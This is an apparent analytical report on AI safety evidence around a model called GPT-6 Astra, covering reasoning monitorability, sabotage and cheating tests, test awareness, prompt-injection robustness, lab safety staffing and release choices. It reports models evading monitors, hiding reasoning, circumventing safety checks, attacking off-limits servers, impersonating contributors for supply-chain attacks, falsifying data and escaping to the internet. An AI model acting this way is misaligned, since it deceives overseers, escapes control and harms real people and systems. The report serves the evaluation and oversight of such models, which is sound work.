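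OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's tests and safeguards, reports a test of how well a second model could monitor Astra. After Astra performed tasks, the monitor answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared the monitor's answers with the known truth. The score depends on both the share of real cases the monitor catches and the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't score well by flagging everything.

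Monitors that read only the reasoning and monitors that saw everything both did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. The main cause is that Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the monitors have less to read. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at length, but it remained in a few tests. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

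Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less skilfully.

Astra can also control what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered the question correctly. It can also do much more without writing any reasoning. UK AISI's tests suggest that the length of task it can complete that way may have grown about tenfold.

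OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use these skills to get away with sabotage. In a reconstruction of OpenAI's own services, staff told the model to do a real coding job while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected weights. A monitor that saw everything and had a low threshold for raising alarms caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's actual monitoring system did less well because it sometimes rated incidents too low in priority to page the security team. Monitoring works only if somebody responds in time, so a detection rate alone can make it look better than it is.

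These results mostly show how well Astra can hide when told to, not how often it would do so without being told. But OpenAI saw some cases where Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew of one, which Sol had not done. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so harmful plans that need long thought should still leave traces. That protection will shrink if models learn to do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning.

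OpenAI doesn't know why control over reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the reasoning to any significant extent, and it doesn't attribute the increase to Astra's architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, urged Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

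The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* says there is a "very high" chance that this kind of monitoring will no longer serve its current purpose within a year. A drop between two models is not enough to predict when a method will stop working, but OpenAI is nearly as pessimistic. It expects that if later models bring similar drops, it will soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It has promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit without new evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not give a figure for that limit when it released Astra, so outsiders can't yet tell how close the company is to it.

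The most likely replacements read a model's internal activity instead of its words. UK AISI tested this approach for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It worked well on small models, but both it and monitors that read the model's output lost accuracy on a larger model that was using tools.

### Good behaviour in tests

OpenAI says it relies mainly on models behaving well and treats monitoring as an extra layer. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra behaves much better than Sol.

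| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety check that had blocked a command | 5% of runs | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits server when a hacking task was too hard | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, without a policy on asking for approval | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

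The difference in the coding simulation is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident, but OpenAI identified misbehaviour there by having a monitor judge the model's reasoning. Astra puts less incriminating material in its reasoning, so it could get fewer flags for the same conduct. The tests with the blocked command, the warnings and the planted server are better evidence because they depend on what the model did. OpenAI also built the first two of these tests after it had finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them.

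A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. OpenAI removed every task where either model's reasoning mentioned this possibility, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This check helps, but it cannot remove tasks where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

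Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found higher rates of test awareness. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, it mentioned being in a test in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo also gave models a simulated research task to see whether they would falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had little time.

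How much could test awareness hide? Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and does so in a share a of runs. If it misbehaves in a share r of all test runs, its rate outside tests is

r / (1 − a).

If Astra recognised the research task as a test in half the runs, and falsified nothing in those runs, its real rate of falsification would be about 0.34 per cent instead of 0.17. To match Sol's 36 per cent, it would have to have recognised the test in more than 99.5 per cent of runs. The awareness Astra expresses therefore cannot explain an improvement this large. Unexpressed awareness could, and testers will find it harder to rule out as models write down less of their reasoning.

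In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

In its published assessments, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, as "low". A lab might raise such a rating because a model behaved worse, because it could do more damage if it misbehaved, or because the evidence of its safety was weaker, so the change does not by itself show that a safeguard failed. The ratings have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate how much the risk grew. The change is still informative because a company has little to gain from rating its new product worse than the old one.

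### Astra's attacks in a simulation

UK AISI's most worrying result about Astra began with an accident in its own testing. It was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. Some agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the institute had switched off the filters that block hacking, to measure the models' full ability, and had given the models internet access to download tools. It had named the networks they could attack, but had not explicitly told them what they were allowed to do on the internet.

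The institute then built a safe version of this situation. It gave models a difficult hacking test in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by chance. Other AI models simulated every response, so the tested models could not reach any real system. UK AISI wanted to see whether a model would mount a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target uses. In some runs, Astra invented identities and made useful contributions to a simulated open-source project to win its developers' trust.

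On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already included results in its system card in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12 per cent.

Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models in the British test, but better than its predecessor, Sol, in OpenAI's test with the planted server, where Sol attacked more than half the time and Astra never did. Both tests gave the model a hacking task that was too hard and a tempting target outside the task. OpenAI had warned that zero attacks on two planted services did not prove that Astra would respect every boundary, and the British result shows that the warning was justified.

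The simulation is much weaker evidence of what Astra would do for a customer. Customers use Astra with filters that block hacking, and most never ask it to hack anything. The result is more relevant when a lab switches safeguards off for an experiment, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in, or when a thief has a copy of the weights. Some of the increase may also come from greater skill, since a better hacker completes more of the attacks it starts.

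Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly believed it was in a simulation, its attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. But models from other companies have mistaken real surroundings for simulated ones before taking actions outside their task, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation does not safely excuse its behavior.

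Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour. In the 499 runs, the instructions did not specify whether the internet was off limits. When they ruled it out more explicitly, Astra showed the behaviour in only 2 of 500 runs. This safeguard takes little effort and labs should use it, although people who set an agent a long task cannot list everything it must not do. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after only an automated reply.

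### How much evaluators can test

Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. For two of them, it had fast access and could see the model's reasoning. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's test awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. Apollo used automation to fit in a great many runs, but it did not have time to study the odd results, design new tests around them and try again.

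Even a large number of clean runs leaves room for rare failures. If a behaviour has a chance p of occurring in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

p ≈ 3/n.

Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs of Apollo's research task with instructions that explained the harm false data would cause. Testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate under those conditions is below about 0.015 per cent. An agent doing a million such tasks a day could still falsify data up to 150 times.

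Long tests allow far fewer runs. One of UK AISI's simulations is a 32-step intrusion into a company network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can do it, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 3 to 56 per cent. UK AISI has also found that models do better when they can use more computing power, so a test that allows little of it can miss an ability that a patient attacker would find.

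Hard tasks are running out as well. In 2025, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. METR had the same problem with its longest software tasks. Models still fail some of the hardest tests. The security company Irregular gives models current, off-the-shelf software and hardware to break into, without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved substantially on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but that neither it nor the comparison model solved any "Elite" ones. Tests like these can stay useful longer than a fixed set of puzzles because developers keep changing the software.

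When a model gets everything right on a capability test, the lab no longer knows how capable it is. A model just able to do the hardest task and one far more capable would both score 100 per cent, yet they may need different safeguards. The lab can't use the score to predict when its models will reach the next capability threshold, or to tell whether another month of training has made the model more dangerous. It also loses one of its simplest arguments for safety, that the model could not do serious harm if it tried. The safety case then has to rest on the model's behaviour and on monitoring, which are harder to check when models can recognise tests and write out less of their reasoning.

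Tests of safeguards also become less useful over time, though a perfect score on them is harder to interpret. OpenAI has retired two sets of tests for malicious instructions because recent models pass nearly all of them. The models may have become that robust, or the attacks may be too old and weak to reveal a problem. To find out, the lab has to pay people or build programs to invent better attacks.

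Evaluators can partly catch up by becoming more efficient. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, which leaves more computing power for uncertain cases. Since the accident, UK AISI has also had to spend time making its own test environment more secure. The capacity to test the most capable models now depends on containing them as well as on asking good questions.

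### AI that does the safety work

If AI could find and repair failures quickly, safeguards might keep up even with fast progress. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which AI models doing safety research mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. The study also compared the models with 28 human researchers.

Ten out of ten is impressive, but the sample is small. If the failures were a random selection of similar problems, the result would support a success rate of at least about 74 per cent, because a system with that rate would succeed on all ten only about 5 per cent of the time. Mitigating a failure means making it rarer or less harmful, not necessarily removing it. The comparison with people shows whether the problems were hard, provided both groups had similar time, computing power and information. Even if the AI systems clearly did better than people, the result would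 apply only to this part of the work.

By the time a researcher receives a target failure, somebody has already noticed it, described it and found a way to tell whether it has gone. Those steps may be the slowest. Let f be the share of serious failures that a lab finds before they do damage, and m the share of those that its researchers fix. The share that remains is

1 − f × m.

If a lab finds 60 per cent of the failures and fixes half of them, 70 per cent remain. If automated researchers fix every failure the lab finds, 40 per cent still remain, and faster repairs cannot reduce that number. OpenAI had this kind of difficulty in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

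OpenAI's work on prompt injection shows that a fix can work better against familiar problems than unfamiliar ones. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. OpenAI generates such attacks with an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trains its models to resist them. In tests with GPT-Red's attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77 per cent for Sol to 0.21 per cent for Astra.

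In a test by Gray Swan, an outside company, using 1,810 attacks from its own competitions, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. If every attempt were equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1 to 0.6 per cent, roughly a factor of 3.5. Automation produced a real gain against these outside attacks and a much larger one against the attacker that OpenAI trained on, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of attacks differ in difficulty. At 0.6 per cent per attempt, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

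A fix can also teach a model to hide a failure. If researchers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals cheating, it may stop cheating or just stop writing about it, and the test score improves either way. An automated researcher that tried only to improve the score would not favour fixes that stop the cheating over fixes that hide it. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without rewarding concealment.

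Labs must also be able to trust the AI model doing the research. OpenAI warns that deliberately poor work on AI safety is among the hardest misbehaviour to detect from a model's actions, because it looks like an honest mistake. The early evidence on Astra is fairly good. UK AISI found no sabotage when it had the model assist with safety research at a simulated company, and Apollo found far less falsified data than with Sol. Both results came from simulations, so a lab should have people repeat a sample of the automated work before relying on the rest.

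### Questions for a lab that calls its safeguards adequate

1. What harm does the claim cover, and does it apply during training and internal use or only to the public product?
2. Who tried to defeat the safeguards, how long did they have, and could they see the model's reasoning?
3. How often did at least one attack succeed when the attacker could keep trying?
4. Did the tests include failures and attacks that the lab had not used in training?
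5. Does the evidence depend on what the model wrote about its behaviour, and how often did it recognise a test?
6. Are the capability tests hard enough for the model to fail some of them?
7. When a monitor raises an alarm, how soon does a person see it, and can that person stop the model?
8. Before testing began, did the lab state which result would make it add safeguards or stop?

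## Moving people and computing power to safety work in time

A lab can take most of a year to hire someone to build the safeguards that a forecast calls for. Finding another specialist in biological misuse, for example, then agreeing terms, waiting out a notice period and teaching the newcomer the lab's systems might take nine months. If capability doubles every four months, nine months is 2.25 doublings, so models will be about 4.8 times as capable by the time the specialist does much useful work. Moving an engineer from another team might take one month, during which capability would grow by a factor of only about 1.2.

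A lab that hires for the problems of its present model will therefore end up with staff for a model it has already replaced, so it has to hire for the problems it forecasts. In the earlier example, models would reach a dangerous level in 15 months and the safeguard took 12 months to build. The lab had three months to spare only if the team already existed. If it first has to spend nine months hiring, it should have started six months ago. If it can reassign people in one month, it has two months to spare.

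Hiring too early costs fairly little. Even at half a million dollars a year, nine months of unneeded salary comes to $375,000, and a large lab could lose hundreds of times as much if a late safeguard forced it to restrict a product. The larger drawback may be that good specialists are scarce, and one hired before a lab needs them could be working on an existing problem at another lab.

### What reassignment loses

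A reassigned engineer already knows the lab's code and its people, but may know little about the new subject. Suppose a job would take a specialist W months, and the engineer works at a fraction q of the specialist's speed. The engineer starts after one month and finishes after 1 + W/q months. A newly hired specialist finishes after 9 + W months. They finish together when

q = W / (W + 8).

| Length of the job for a specialist | Speed at which a reassigned engineer finishes at the same time as a new hire |
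|---|---|
| 3 months | 27% of a specialist's |
| 12 months | 60% |
| 24 months | 75% |

Almost any competent engineer already at the lab will finish a short job before a new hire could, but on a two-year project the engineer has to be nearly as good as the specialist to finish first. If a job takes a specialist 12 months and the engineer works at half speed, the engineer alone finishes after 25 months and the new hire alone after 21, counting one month before the engineer can start and nine before the specialist can. If the lab reassigns the engineer and starts recruiting on the same day, the engineer has done a third of the work when the specialist arrives, and together they finish after a little over 14 months, provided they can divide the work.

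Some safety work suits ordinary engineers well. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing outside software with its own. Experienced software engineers can do both kinds of work. Reinforcement learning staff also have a useful background for alignment, because they design the tasks and graders that models learn to cheat.

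In other work, a lack of expertise can cause mistakes as well as delays. An evaluator without laboratory experience may not recognise that a model's answer solves the step at which most attempts to grow a pathogen fail, and could finish on time and report that the model is safe. That would leave the lab worse off than if it knew it had no evaluation.

Newcomers also take up the time of the people they join. If 100 engineers each need one day of help a week from an experienced colleague, they occupy 20 specialists full time. A lab that moves a large group at once may get less safety work done in the first few weeks than it did before the move.

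### Anthropic's reassignments

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Better security contributes to safety by making a model's weights harder to steal, but reliability work mostly keeps the service running, which a company with paying customers would want anyway.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models). More than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* also describes two groups, while Rojas gives a single figure of more than 100 people from those three teams. Two groups seem more likely, since both of the other accounts describe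 the 100 as additional.

Where safety staff come from matters as much as how many there are. Someone who moves from a pretraining team to monitoring shortens the safeguard lead time and may also delay their old team's next capability gain, while a new recruit only shortens the lead time. Moving senior leaders probably slows capability work more than moving the same number of other staff, because leaders decide what others work on.

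These figures don't include Anthropic's total staff, so the share they represent can't be calculated. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, ran a research lab of about 500 people in December 2025. Moving 130 people would take about a quarter of a lab that size, which would be a change of direction. In a company with 3,000 technical employees, it would take about 4 per cent, which might be less than a year's normal turnover.

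The dates also limit what the November group can do. Anthropic announced the move together with a delay of its next pretraining run until January 2027. If reassigned engineers need a month to become useful, those who moved in December will have only weeks before the run is due to start. They can contribute much more afterwards, since a model needs alignment training and monitoring for months after pretraining begins. The dozens who moved earlier had a better chance of influencing the January decision.

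### OpenAI's computing power

A lab can move computing power to safety work faster than it can move people, who may need retraining. It can give a cluster of chips to another team within days, but every other team wants those chips too.

Chen told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that OpenAI had shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that the company now monitors all its training runs as well as its deployed models.

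How much of this goes to new research depends on how much computing power monitoring uses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs 20 per cent as much as running the monitored models. At that rate, it would take 5 per cent of the company's computing power if those models use a quarter of the total, and 10 per cent if they use half. Monitoring could therefore account for everything Chen described, leaving nothing extra for inventing better safeguards. Running a monitor still puts resources into safety, and OpenAI badly needed one in May. But it mainly protects against misbehaviour that the present monitor can recognise, and OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor.

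OpenAI pays for the monitoring itself instead of charging customers, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes, while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Future shareholders may ask whether the company could spend less, so it is important for outsiders to have a figure they can follow from year to year, rather than a range given once in an interview.

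### The promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI had already promised a much larger share of its computing power to safety. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20 per cent to the work of a new "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal, quoted by Shapira in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years".

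The team never got the computing power. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI turned down the team's requests for it. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other leaders, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither responded to the magazine's requests for comment. In December 2023, the team published one set of experiments, in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but a source said the lack of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

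Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into a four-year project, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The wording of the promise made it easy to break. OpenAI had offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, for use over four years. This fixed amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 total would be less than 7 per cent of the 2024 total and about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. The company also set no yearly schedule that outsiders could check, so it could tell a team that received very little in its first year that its share would come later.

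OpenAI's leaders could break the promise without cancelling it, by refusing one request at a time. Each refusal could have had a sensible reason, such as a product launch that month. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left and talked to reporters.

Chen's 5 to 10 per cent is smaller, but it is better than a promise because he was describing a shift that OpenAI had already made. Still, the superalignment team lost out in the competition for computing power, and that competition continues. Chen helps decide which research ideas get computing power, and the interview with Core Memory describes him ranking about 300 internal projects. By early 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, internal projects were struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing credits and approvals.

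Safety may also depend on the same executive. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, in the newsletter Intelligibberish, cites The Information as reporting that OpenAI made Chen responsible for safety and its president, Greg Brockman, responsible for security. This account is second-hand, and the structure may have changed since. If it is right, Chen can move resources to safety work faster than an outsider could, but he can also withdraw them.

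### OpenAI's Head of Preparedness

A lab can improve its chances of acting in time by making one senior person responsible for looking ahead. OpenAI created such a post but has had trouble keeping anyone in it.

The job Sam Altman advertised in December 2025 covered hacking, biological capabilities and the safety of self-improving systems. According to The Decoder, he also mentioned AI's effects on users' mental health. The salary was $555,000 a year plus shares. Rogelberg reported Altman's warning that it would be "a stressful job" and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

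Aleksander Madry, the first person to lead preparedness at OpenAI, held the job for less than a year. In 2024 the company reassigned him to work on AI reasoning, with safety as only part of his job. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved in 2025 to run the company's recruiting.

In February 2026 OpenAI appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, to lead AI safety. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". OpenAI filled the post within about two months of advertising it, compared with nine months in the staffing example, because it hired someone who already knew the field. But a specialist who moves between frontier labs does not increase the number of people doing this work. Leike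 had also moved between the two labs, leaving OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024.

Scandinaro led the team for about six months. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved it at the end of July 2026, within two weeks of discovering that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that OpenAI called the change part of "streamlining", after Altman asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

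An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson added that strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, updated an earlier account of the closure to include this reply.

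The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, specialists in each area work under separate leaders, and Scandinaro's new subject matches one of the three that OpenAI listed. They disagree about whether this is still a team. Under this arrangement, a cybersecurity specialist who works beside the engineers building cyber safeguards may hear of problems sooner. But dangers can span more than one area, as when the July agents combined hacking with unauthorised cooperation. Someone has to notice when two moderate risks add up to a severe one, and that job now seems to belong to Jain, along with the rest of safety.

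No one who has held the post appears to have had the power to stop a release alone. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. The head can influence the decision through the team's evidence and advice, but the leaders can accept the advice and still launch.

OpenAI's leaders sometimes hold models back, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but this protection depends on their willingness to do so again when a rival has just released something better. A stronger rule would let the person responsible for severe risks stop a release until the board's committee had heard the case. That person could still be wrong, but there would be a record of any decision to overrule them.

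### Signs that safety work is falling behind

Outsiders can often tell when a lab's staffing plan fails, even though they cannot see the plan itself. The easiest sign to check is a vacant senior safety post. If capability doubles every four months, models become 2.8 times as capable during a six-month vacancy, while nobody in particular is planning for them. Frequent turnover does similar damage because each new head needs time to learn the job.

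It is also a bad sign if nobody responsible for safety has ever delayed a launch that the rest of the company wanted. Every model may have been ready on time, but when progress is fast, it is more likely that safety staff cannot delay a launch or have learned not to try. A lab should publish its total computing power, the share that goes to safety, and how much of that share is spent running existing monitors. Without all three figures, outsiders could see a steady share and miss that the computing power left for new safeguards had disappeared.

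Resignations are harder to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the company had lost nearly half of them within months. Even after hiring replacements, a team takes time to recover, because much of what people know about a lab's models is not written down.

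The departures continued in the summer of 2026, when the chief ethicist Chloé Bakalar, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI. The chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer also left that summer, and several other senior people left or changed jobs, so some of this was turnover throughout the company. The newsletter thezvi reported in October, in *AI #189*, that OpenAI had fired three safety employees. Outsiders would need to know the reasons before treating the firings as evidence that the company was silencing critics.

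Anthropic has lost people over the same fears. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there, left the industry in September because he thought the labs were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027. He was criticizing the whole industry, so his departure gives little reason to think that Anthropic in particular was neglecting its safeguards.

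Resignations are most informative when people leave with a specific complaint that others can check. Leike's complaint about computing power could be checked, and Fortune's other sources supported it. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, made a broader complaint when he left in the autumn of 2026. He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that the company repairs safety problems only after they appear, and that this makes some failures certain. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wanted labs to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in redundancy so that one failure does not cause a disaster.

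The record partly supports him. According to the New York Times, OpenAI employees had warned executives, including Brockman, months before the July attack that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the attack. A shortage of specialists had little to do with the delay, since employees had already identified the problem. But OpenAI strengthened its controls on GPT-6 Astra before it had proof that the model was dangerous, which a purely reactive company would not have done.

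OpenAI replies that it recognises the need to move faster, has slowed development and has held back models that do not meet its standards. Chen described the known break-ins as accidents in testing that occurred in one cluster in May and June and involved a few models and flawed procedures that the company has since dropped. On the day of his interview, however, OpenAI published a report on another escape to the internet, the first since it took preventive measures.

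He also said that OpenAI had improved communication between its research and security teams, so that they hand problems over faster. This could matter more than adding another hundred engineers. OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 in that time. A lab can avoid most of that delay by making sure that a warning reaches someone who can act on it.

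Amodei's answer to the staffing problem is that good safety practice attracts good staff. In his November essay, he writes that many people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives specialists some influence over labs where they do not work, but that influence is limited because a lab can hire a well-known safety researcher without providing the computing power or authority to do the job.

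Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted and how strong it was would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Chen has since said that OpenAI will not let itself fall far behind the frontier. That limits how much more computing power the company can move from training to safety while its rivals don't do the same.

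## Deciding when, and to whom, to release a model

A lab with a finished model can release it to everyone, release it with some abilities blocked, give it first to vetted customers, delay the release, or keep the model for itself. The best choice depends on whether the lab is more worried about people misusing the model or about the model's own behaviour, and on how soon someone else will have an equally capable model.

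### The case for each option

General release spreads the benefits most widely. A small hospital can use the model to look for flaws in its own software without persuading the lab that it deserves access, and many more users will find faults in the model that a few hundred testers missed. General release is a good choice when the model adds little to what attackers can already do.

If only a few abilities are dangerous, the lab can block those and release the rest. Most customers never ask for help with a virus or an exploit, so the block doesn't affect them, but it also stops people who have honest reasons to ask. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's remark that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers.

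Vetted access gives the dangerous abilities to people who can use them for defence, such as the makers of a web browser, and a lab can watch a few hundred accounts more closely than millions. But the vetting can be uneven. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus (the document a company gives investors before first selling shares to the public) that it verifies customers differently depending on how they get access to its models.

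Filters and vetting fail in different ways. Suppose 1,000 attackers sign up for a filtered model, each makes 100 attempts, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past the filter. About 95 of the attackers will get at least one harmful answer. Now suppose that 50 vetted organisations have the unfiltered model, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account. The chance that at least one of them does is about 40 per cent, and the thief would then have all of the model's abilities until somebody noticed. A filter may be good enough against an attack that takes hundreds of steps, because it has a chance to block each one, but it is a poor choice when a single answer could do great harm.

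Delaying a release makes sense when the lab knows what it will do with the time, such as retraining a filter, and what result would end the wait. Withholding the model indefinitely makes more sense if nobody knows how to make it safe, or if a better successor is close. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan in August 2026 to release an internal model it called "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos, the company's strongest product line. A lab may also withhold a model because it costs too much to run, so an unreleased model isn't necessarily dangerous.

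### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It announced the model in February but published only a small version, with about a twelfth as many weights, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam, or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. During those nine months it studied how convincing people found the text and built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of Anthropic, points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

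Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size in August 2019, before OpenAI's November release. They trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI's nine-month delay therefore kept a model like GPT-2 from the public for only six months.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tested it for dangerous behaviour, and the company trained it to refuse harmful requests more often. But Microsoft had been running a version of GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot for five weeks before the official launch, so part of the public was already using the model. Unlike GPT-2, GPT-4 stayed on OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers, so the companies could change its filters or switch it off after launch.

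### Learning from weaker models

In 2023, according to Business Standard, Altman argued for deploying more capable systems gradually so that society could adapt and policymakers could respond. This is an argument against secrecy as well as haste. If capability doubles every four months and a lab releases a model every two, each model is about 1.4 times as capable as the last. If the lab releases nothing for eight months, the next model is four times as capable, and schools, employers and the police have to deal with the whole change at once.

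The argument for gradual release works only if people learn something from one model that still applies to the next. The lack of known misuse of GPT-2 may have meant only that its text wasn't good enough to be worth misusing, and nobody could have learned from GPT-2 how to protect a browser from GPT-6 Astra. Some institutions are also too slow to respond between releases. If a new model came out every two months, there would be six releases in the time it takes a legislature to pass a law, if it needs a year. Gradual release seems best suited to changes that people can notice and correct along the way, such as students handing in essays written by a chatbot. It does little about an ability that appears suddenly and causes severe harm the first time somebody uses it.

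The two main arguments about release can therefore conflict, because gradual learning is a reason to give everyone each new model soon, while protecting software is a reason to make most people wait.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender's head start lasts from the day defenders get an ability until the day attackers get it from any source:

head start = earliest date attackers get the ability − date defenders get it.

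The lab controls when defenders get access and when it releases the ability itself, but not when a competitor releases a similar model, someone publishes an open one, or a thief gets into a vetted account.

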